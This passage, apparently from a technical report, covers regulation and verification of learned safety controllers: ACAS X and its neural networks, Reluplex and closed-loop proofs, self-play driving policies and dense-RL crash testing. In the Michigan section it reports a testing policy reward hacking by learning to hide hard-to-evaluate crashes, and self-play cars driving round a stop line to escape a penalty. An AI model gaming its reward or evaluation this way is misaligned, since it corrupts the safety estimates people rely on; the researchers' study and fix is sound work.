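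The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They cover the same duties a learned traffic signal would have if it counted as high-risk, including monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will then need one assessment instead of two, but says the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, learned safety functions have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing ones. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products would not have applied during that period anyway, because the amendment also postponed them to August 2028.

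The dispute over frozen policies affects these requirements too. Under the AI Act as adopted, an AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires third-party assessment. If a frozen policy is not self-evolving, it does not need assessment by a notified body, so it would probably also be exempt from the monitoring and incident-reporting duties that start in 2028.

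The amendment also clarifies what the AI Act means by a safety component. A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, so a planner sold only to move trailers faster fits the exclusion. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. It would therefore include the simulated tugs' policy, which had no backup, but could reasonably be read to exclude a planner backed up by independent brakes.

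## Aircraft collision avoidance and the verification of its neural networks

An independent brake protects people from a truck's planning errors because stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its last defence against a mid-air collision must select a manoeuvre. Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses hand-written rules to instruct pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), since 2009, according to *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development* (2019).

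*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists four versions of the system: Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters and air taxis. The page describes the method as machine learning, but it did not use RL. A program calculated the best advice from an explicit model of how aircraft and pilots behave. Researchers later used supervised learning to train neural networks to reproduce the results for the drone version.

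### Computing the cost table

In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces such failures to TCAS predicting only one future, in which pilots respond as expected.

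ACAS X works with probabilities instead. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that RL uses. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. A near mid-air collision has a large penalty. Advisories have small penalties, with extra ones for reversing an earlier advisory or requiring a faster climb.

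An RL program has to discover by acting which states tend to follow which actions. The ACAS X designers wrote those probabilities down in advance, so a method called dynamic programming can calculate the expected cost of every state on a grid:

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

Here J(s) is the expected total cost from state s, c(s, a) is the cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next states.

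The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1 and an advisory has a penalty of 0.01. One second before the possible collision, with the aircraft at the same height, doing nothing leads to a near collision 60% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.6. A climb advisory lowers the chance to 20%, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. The program stores "climb" and 0.21 for that state, then uses the 0.21 to calculate values for the states one second earlier. Q-learning approaches the same values in many small steps, using sampled outcomes.

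The real table covered up to 10 million states and took up about 300 MB. A desktop computer calculated it in about 10 minutes. In flight, the system estimates once a second how likely each state is, then looks up the advisory with the lowest average cost. Manufacturers can update the system by loading a new table, without changing any code.

The table is the best policy only for the model used to compute it. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. The resulting policy gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because the model assumes the pilot would respond too late, although a real pilot who reacted in three seconds might have avoided it. The actual model therefore assigns probabilities to many response times. It still weighs the penalty for a near collision against the penalty for an alert,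 so with the numbers above, the system would alert only if doing so lowered the risk of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

### Tuning and testing on simulated encounters

Near mid-air collisions are too rare in radar recordings to measure directly, so developers use encounter models, which are statistical descriptions of how pairs of aircraft move. A simulator draws an encounter from the model and moves both aircraft forward. It also applies models of the sensors and the avoidance logic, then records the outcome (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). The ACAS X team combined such encounters with more than 100,000 recorded ones that had set off TCAS alerts, simulations of specific procedures such as landings on parallel runways, and deliberately difficult stress tests.

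The team went through six rounds of tests and adjustments. The main safety measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. ACAS X scored 0.048 and TCAS 0.0896, a reduction of 46%. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe this as a 47% reduction in one place and a 54% improvement in another, but the 54% is apparently the share of TCAS's risk that remained with ACAS X.

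Unnecessary alerts also mattered because they disrupt pilots and controllers. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. The paper reports that ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS, although the counts in its chart add up to 34% fewer. On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, over a third more, because the designers had not included those approaches in the model.

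The FAA planned a flight test for 2013, with the new logic inside an existing TCAS unit, to check that it worked in the air as it had in simulation and that crews found the alerts acceptable. NASA flew ACAS Xu on its Ikhana drone in 2014. Collisions are rare even in dangerous encounters, so a few dozen planned encounters cannot measure their rate, and the evidence on collision rates comes from simulation. RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, published a standard for ACAS Xa in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020, both of which rely on numeric tables.

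### Why researchers tried 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu can advise a drone to turn, which requires a larger table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are at the same height, and the previous advisory. The grid has 120 million points. Each point holds five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

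The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid reduced it to just over 2 GB, still too much for certified avionics. The team judged that anything under 120 MB would fit. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying that hardware would be slow and expensive.

A neural network with about 600,000 weights reproduced the table's scores in 2.4 MB. But it took 50 times as long as looking them up in the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. The team therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at equal height. Only one network runs for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

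The first set of small networks raised the risk of a near collision by 25%. The team fixed this by removing a sudden jump in the scores that the networks could not reproduce, and by training on the final advice that the table gives after later adjustments. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table. The difference is about 21 events, so the networks were about as safe as the table on average. They reversed their advice more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

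### How Reluplex checks every input in a region

Simulating ten million encounters still leaves gaps between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a solver that can check a whole region of inputs at once, and tried it on the 45 networks. One property they checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

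Each network has six layers of 50 units, or 300 in total. A unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and adds a constant. It passes the result on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. If b is the sum and f the output, there are two cases:

- on: b ≥ 0 and f = b
- off: b ≤ 0 and f = 0

Within each case every relation is linear. The solver adds the limits on the inputs (for this property, a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a nearly head-on course and high speeds) and the outcome the engineers want to rule out, that "clear of conflict" has the best score. It then searches for values that satisfy all these constraints. If none exist, the property holds for every input in the region. Otherwise, the values it finds describe an encounter in which the network gives the wrong answer.

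In a simple example, a network has one input x and two units, with b = x for the first and b = −x for the second, and its output y is the sum of the units' outputs. To check whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between −0.4 and 0.4, the solver goes through each on/off combination. If only the first unit is on, y = x, and if only the second is on, y = −x, so y is at most 0.4 in either case. If both are on or both are off, x must be 0, so y is also 0. Therefore y never reaches 0.5 in this range.

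A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, even if some units' outputs f don't match their inputs b. It then repairs those units one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. Each split also narrows the range of values elsewhere, and after splitting about 10% of the units, the solver could often resolve the rest without splitting them.

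Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, of which the table shows five.

| Property in words | Networks | Outcome | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
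| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last violation was an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown a mismatch, and the team planned to retrain the network. The team decided that the 35 violations in the third row were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. That may be right, but a safety case should record the reasons whenever engineers drop a property after a system has failed it.

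These proofs are stronger than the model check of the delivery vehicle because Reluplex analyses the network itself, while the model check examined a simplified chain built from sample missions. One weakness is that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. It monitors the rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee the result.

### Correct advice that still ends in a collision

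Proving that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter doesn't show that the aircraft will escape. The property covers distances up to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. The aircraft would therefore meet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn moves a drone only about 20 feet sideways. A network that alternated between left and right turns would also satisfy the property, even though the drone would fly almost straight on.

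Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in closed loop, together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same height.

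One verification method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs, so the network can receive only a finite number of inputs. The method then starts from the collisions, which it divides into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it finds the states one second earlier from which the network's advice leads to that group, then the states a second before those, and so on. If the chain reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the system can lead a drone from a safe distance into a collision.

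The program usually found such a chain in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In some cases the drone was slow and turned too late, and an earlier alert might prevent those collisions. In a more troubling case, a faster aircraft came up from behind while the drone was already moving away from its path. The system turned the drone back into that path and caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The risk ratio can hide such cases because it measures only the net change in near collisions.

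In another case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these encounters. When the two aircraft were also converging in height, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations produced 0.07 collisions on average, so a single batch had a 93% chance of producing none. By the formula for failure-free trials, a batch with no collisions would support a claim of less than one collision in 500,000 encounters, and that claim would be true even though the fault remained.

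Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a proof that took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks did allow a collision. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to keep the rounding step in the product. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the unsafe region to account for this.

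The assumption about the intruder also limits the proof. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre. This objection applies to Bak and Tran's positive result but not to the collisions they found, because a system that fails against an intruder flying straight is unsafe however it handles other manoeuvres.

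### What verifiers could handle by 2025–26

The ACAS Xu networks are now mainly a historical test case. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents their verification as a worked example for users of the company's 2026 software. The verifier named in the title, α,β-CROWN, took first place in the field's 2025 competition. It encloses each undecided unit between straight lines, propagates these bounds through the network on a graphics processor, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

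*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tools that competed on 25 sets of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because a false proof is worse than no answer. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The problem sets include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Problems on image classifiers usually ask whether small changes to one picture could alter the answer, which leaves most units firmly on or off. The ACAS Xu properties instead cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed.

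Driving policies that work from camera images are much larger still. Nvidia's Alpamayo, for example, has about 10 billion weights. Writing down the property to be verified is harder than handling their size. "The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" is a limit on one input of an ACAS Xu network, but nobody can express "a child is stepping off the kerb" as limits on pixel values. Bak and Tran's method works for a network of any size because it only has to run the network, but the number of grid points multiplies with each input. Ten values for each of the delivery vehicle's 48 sensor readings would make 10⁴⁸ points.

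Verification is feasible for smaller learned controllers, such as the policy that sets speed limits on I-24, which has five inputs and five possible outputs, like a single ACAS Xu network. A verifier could search for every state in which traffic is crawling and the policy does not choose 30 mph, an error that appeared in the simulated tests. It could not show whether drivers would slow down, because that depends on the closed loop.

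ARCH-COMP is a competition for closed-loop verification. In its 2026 report on neural network controllers, Sasaki et al. (2026) describe it as a complement to VNN-COMP, which checks single decisions, and say that the teams had to compromise on which problems to use. A safety case for a controller should state which kind of proof it contains, because a claim about collisions needs a closed-loop proof, and a proof about single decisions supports only a claim about the network's outputs.

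### European and American guidance

Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet used neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since made the most progress towards rules for them. It first issued a concept paper with guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications, which assist a person, and Level 2 applications, which work together with one. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

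The proposal covers the same two levels and, according to EASA's notice, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviation was already on the Act's list of products regulated mainly through their sector's own law when machinery was added in July 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning (RL), which EASA will add to the framework later. A likely reason is that an RL policy has no fixed dataset to assess, the same problem that led to AMLAS-RL.

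The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of correct scores, so their training method would fall within EASA's proposal. Their use on a drone might fall outside it if the drone carries out the turn with no person involved. It is less clear how the proposal would treat a network trained by supervised learning to copy an RL policy. The training data would be fixed and could be inspected, but every answer in it would come from a policy that EASA has no method for assessing.

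The US FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in use, and favours an incremental approach. It sets out principles and planned work but no requirements that an applicant could meet to certify a network, whether trained by RL or otherwise. A developer whose problem has only a few inputs might do better to follow ACAS X and store the finished policy as a table, then test every entry.

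## Driving policies trained and tested in simulation

Aircraft collision avoidance has few enough inputs to fit in a table, but a car in city traffic may have dozens of road users around it, and no developer can check every combination. Developers therefore depend on simulated traffic to train a driving policy and to estimate how often it crashes. Apple's GIGAFLOW research project uses RL to train the driver, and a University of Michigan project uses it to train the traffic around a car so that the car's failures appear sooner.

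### A driver trained against copies of itself

In self-play, a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all the road users, from pedestrians to lorries. In a full training run, the road users cover 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and uses no recordings of human drivers. The roads come from eight synthetic maps totalling 136 km of lanes, which the team stretched and flipped into 128 variants.

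Every 0.3 seconds, each agent receives the positions and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the signals. It then picks one of 12 changes in acceleration. The main terms of the reward function are:

- 1 point for reaching a waypoint or the final goal;
- a loss of α + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second and α lies between 0 and 3;
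- a loss of up to 3 points for leaving the road;
- a loss of up to 1 point for crossing a stop line at a red light.

Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position, reversing and progress. The simulator draws most of the weights at random for each agent, and each agent receives only its own. At 10 m/s, a driver with α = 3 loses 4 points in a crash, while a driver with α = 0 loses 1, the value of a single waypoint. The traffic therefore contains careless drivers whom the others cannot recognise in advance. The team also blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles at times and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason.

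Discounting can make running a long red light more rewarding than waiting. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a 60-second wait (200 steps) cuts the value of everything after it by 18%. An agent that expects 10 more points on its trip would lose 1.8 by waiting and at most 1 by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, which reduces the same agent's loss from waiting to 0.33 points. They found that the policy still waits at the longer lights in other simulators.

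### Benchmark scores and the remaining crashes

The team tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators built by others. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km through synthetic towns with scripted hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds that start from recorded real traffic, and the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. The policy beat the best earlier results in all three, including results from policies built for only one simulator.

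In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. They attribute 104 to the other cars' behaviour, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision under way. They count the other five as avoidable and the policy's fault.

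The team itself judged which crashes were the policy's fault, but it published videos so that others can check. Most of its explanations are plausible, because Waymax also registers collisions in 0.61% of the recorded human drives, more than the policy's 0.43%. But even five at-fault crashes are a lot for so little driving. Each scene is under 100 metres long, so together they cover at most 4,400 km, which means at least one at-fault crash per 880 km.

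### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long simulated run, the policy drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, before it hit anything or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human averages of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

The conditions in that run were much easier than in training. All 50 drivers in each world were copies of the policy with the collision weight at its maximum. The team also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, used regular traffic lights, raised the decision rate to 15 per second and made each car perceive the others as 10 cm larger on each side. The Waymax crash rate is over 3,000 times as high as in that run. Some of that difference probably comes from Waymo's choice of busy scenes, but much of it may arise because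 the other drivers in Waymax were not copies of the policy.

How far the copies differ from people is partly known from a Waymo test, which measures how closely simulated road users reproduce recorded ones. GIGAFLOW scored 0.619, compared with 0.659 for the best policy trained on recordings and 0.722 for recorded human driving. A policy that keeps every vehicle stationary scores 0.501, so GIGAFLOW beats that policy by only about half as much as recorded human driving does. GIGAFLOW's weakest result was on speed, where it scored 0.26 and the recorded humans 0.56.

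### A second attempt, for the streets of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried the same approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run the policy on a real car. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, one on 630 years of simulated driving and the other on 57. The table gives scores out of 100.

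| Benchmark | Best earlier result | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, Transformer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Waymax (the Apple team's own score) | 94.3 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The smaller scale may explain much of the gap, but the errors are still informative. The reward penalised crossing a red stop line, but the simulator drew that line only across the lane entering the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. The other 84% were largely due to CARLA's definition of a violation, which also includes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

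Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a crash, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The reward did not penalize ignoring the lines, so the cars had settled on their own convention, which worked because both cars followed it, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

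PlusAI (2026), a self-driving company, writes that cooperative behaviour emerges on its own in self-play. The drivers at the Tartu junctions did cooperate, but by rules that people do not follow. The policy cooperated less with pedestrians, and drove across in front of them 15% of the time when they were walking over a crossing. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

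It matters that all the drivers in Apple's long run were cautious, because 49% of the collisions in the Tartu training data involved a car with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range. If cars meet at random, only about 19% of pairs include such a car, so those pairs crashed at least four times as often as the rest.

### Making rare crashes common and weighting them back

The Michigan project addresses a different problem, which is that a reasonably good car crashes too rarely for ordinary simulation to measure its crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from a traffic simulator in which recordings of human driving determine how likely each manoeuvre is. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more common and corrects for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

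Suppose a nearby car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 2% of such cases. The true crash rate is then 2 per million trips, and a tester would wait 500,000 trips on average to see one crash. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on every second trip, 1,000 trips produce about 500 cut-ins and 10 crashes. Each crash then receives a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its raised one:

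w = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 2 per million. If a crash requires several unlikely manoeuvres in a row, its weight is the product of the weights of the steps.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane motorway. It crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives in natural traffic and 3.21 times per 1,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times as often. The team wanted an estimate of the crash rate accurate to within 30%, which takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives in natural traffic. The method needed 91,000 adversarial drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. If every crash had equal weight, about 9,400 would have been enough, but a few crashes with large weights dominate the sum.

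An RL policy controls when the simulated traffic becomes dangerous. It outputs the probability that the most threatening nearby car now makes its worst manoeuvre, while all the other cars behave as recorded. The reward is zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a crash, in proportion to the crash's weights. This allows reward hacking by the testing policy, which loses nothing on crashes it never produces. When the policy learned from its own drives, the simulated crash rate rose during training but the weighted estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues explain that this training can teach the policy to hide crashes that are difficult to evaluate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed traffic policy that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

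### What "dense" training leaves out

Ordinary RL fails at this task because almost none of the data concerns crashes. In most of the 0.1-second time steps, no manoeuvre by the surrounding cars would change the risk, yet these steps still add random noise to the learning signal. Dense RL deletes them and joins the remaining steps together. The team chooses which steps to keep using a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second.

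In one comparison, the traffic earned 20 points for each crash it caused. Dense RL discarded 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data never improved. In one learned crash, a vehicle cuts in and makes the tested car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a vehicle behind changes lanes into it. Dense RL drops the 28 steps between the two manoeuvres, so credit for the crash passes directly back to the cut-in. The GIGAFLOW team filters its data for a similar reason. It discards the roughly 80% of steps whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions, which made training 2.3 times faster.

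### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware. RL controlled only the traffic, while the car used a conventional planner. The car drove on two test tracks in Michigan, a 4 km motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the urban streets of Mcity. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio. The car physically braked and swerved in response to them, but collisions with them caused no damage.

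The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. Ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, so the method was about 160,000 to 180,000 times faster. These track results account for the upper end of the reported range of 10³ to 10⁵. In the simulations with the full traffic model, the method was about 900 to 2,400 times faster. The team used a simpler model for the tracks because even 10,000 laps were too many for a university group. A buyer of such a service should therefore expect a gain in the thousands with realistic traffic.

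The crash rate behind the track result also looks doubtful. At about 30 crashes in 25 million laps of 4 km, the car would crash once in 3.3 million km, a quarter as often as the average American driver. Yet Feng and colleagues write in the same paper that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. The loop has no junctions or pedestrians, which explains part of the difference, but the simplified traffic may also have given way too readily.

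### From the simulator to a real car

Either result would need three things before it counted as evidence in a safety case for a real car. The most basic is a simulator checked against real traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with their simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in five times as often as simulated ones, the weights in the example above are five times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

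Rare events also expose faults in the simulator. The GIGAFLOW team found that very rare bugs, if left unfixed, would account for most of the remaining collisions and off-road events. Some came from gaps under a millimetre wide in the maps. The engineers had to watch recordings and fix the faults, which also meant that they decided which crashes were real. Even in another simulator, CARLA, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress until the team varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training.

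The simulated road users must also behave as people do around the car being tested. GIGAFLOW's traffic is not based on human data. The Michigan traffic is better supported because its probabilities come from large recordings of drivers in the Ann Arbor area, but those drivers were reacting to other people and may treat a hesitant driverless car differently.

The hardest requirement is covering events that nobody modelled. Importance sampling can raise the probability of an event only if the simulator contains it. Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving scene but mainly vary two, moving vehicles and road geometry, which leaves out weather and roadworks. Both projects also give the car the positions of other road users, so neither tests whether its cameras would detect a person behind a parked van.

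### Transfer to real vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on moving RL policies to real cars mostly concerns control and perception. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a trained policy ran on a real vehicle without further training, because the method keeps the real car aligned with a virtual one. The two stayed close, and the researchers left higher speeds for later work. This shows that a car can carry out the policy's commands, but not that the commands are safe among other drivers.

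*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports simulated collision rates for policies prepared for real vehicles. One policy, in its original form, had a collision rate of 0.85 to 0.95 during training. With the new method, the rate fell sharply, to between 0.31 and 0.48, only when the policy switched from a perfect overhead view to a degraded one. It fell because the policy drove far more cautiously and covered much shorter distances. On a busy street, this would reduce collisions but cause congestion.

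To produce policies that drive from camera images, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) first trains a GIGAFLOW-style teacher that receives exact positions, then trains image-based networks to imitate it. Imitation reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL directly from images. The network in the car would be trained to imitate an RL policy, so evidence about the teacher would not automatically apply to it.

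Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads, and write that techniques for transferring policies from simulation to reality have to come first. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of either project's simulated crash rates with crash rates on real roads.

### Whether simulation can carry the argument or only rank candidates

Feng and colleagues are optimistic. They write that because their natural traffic comes entirely from recorded driving, results in it can represent a car's safety in the real world. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), Feng expects dense RL to make it possible to use AI to validate safety-critical systems in general. He told Tsinghua University that such research will be critical for the manufacturers, governments and insurers who decide whether self-driving cars are ready for large-scale use.

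A strong argument for this view is the amount of driving it would save. The basic experiment used 190 million natural drives, totaling 76 million km, and each new version of the software would need them again. The adversarial traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining. ACAS X is a precedent, though its simulated encounters usually involve only two aircraft and a few variables.

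The more cautious view is that simulation can be used to find faults and choose which version to road-test, but crash rates must be measured on the road. Ranking versions requires less accuracy than estimating crash rates because errors that affect all the versions being compared partly cancel. For example, a simulator that makes every hazard five times too rare would still rank two versions in the same order.

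A simulator can still rank two versions in the wrong order if its error affects only some hazards. Suppose that, per million km, version A has one crash because of cut-ins and four because of pedestrians, while version B has three because of cut-ins and one because of pedestrians. B is safer, with four crashes to A's five. A simulator with a fifth of the real pedestrian hazards would give A 1.8 crashes and B 3.2, so A would be wrongly chosen for the road. The Tartu scores show that this is a practical risk, since the Deep Sets network beat the Transformer on the LAV routes but lost to it on the Longest6 routes and in Waymax. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, with training a single car, and found no consistent advantage for self-play across six closed-loop tests.

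The present evidence supports the cautious view, though a ranking from a single simulator is also weak evidence. The optimists could strengthen their case by predicting events that are common enough to count on the road. Feng and colleagues already compare near misses in their accelerated and natural traffic, using measures such as the time to collision and the distance between bumpers. If the simulator predicts one serious near miss per 1,000 km for a given car, driving that car 100,000 km on public roads should produce about 100, enough to check the rate to within about 20%. A simulator that passed this test for several cars and cities would deserve much more trust for the hazards it contains, but only road driving would reveal the hazards it leaves out.

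## Robotaxis on public roads: validation, recalls and stalled cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record of any company running driverless cars on public roads. It carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Waymo reports over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

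Between December 2025 and November 2026 Waymo also filed five recall notices about its driving software. In a US software recall, the company reports a defect to NHTSA, explains how it was discovered, and installs an update, usually without taking cars off the road. The notices are therefore dated records of faults that got through Waymo's own tests.

### What reinforcement learning contributes to the planner

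Lu, Fu and colleagues, a team from Waymo and Google, published *Imitation Is Not Enough* in 2022. They trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving with an objective that has two parts:

maximise E[Q(s, a)] + λ E[log π(a_human | s)]

The training objective has two parts, balanced by the weight λ. The first is the RL term, in which Q is the estimated return of the policy's own action and the reward penalises collisions and leaving the road. The second is the imitation term, which increases with the probability the policy gives to what the human driver did. Imitation works well in ordinary traffic because the recordings contain plenty of examples. They contain few examples of rare near misses, so the RL term supplies most of the guidance there. On the most difficult test scenarios, the combined policy failed over 38% less often than one trained by imitation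 alone.

That research result did not describe the software in the cars. Waymo's December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, came closer. It describes a model called the Driver, which Waymo trains by RL in simulation, and a second model, the Critic, which evaluates the driving. It also describes a form of runtime guard that checks the trajectories the Driver proposes. Waymo has not disclosed the reward function, or how much of the cars' behaviour comes from RL rather than imitation or hand-written rules.

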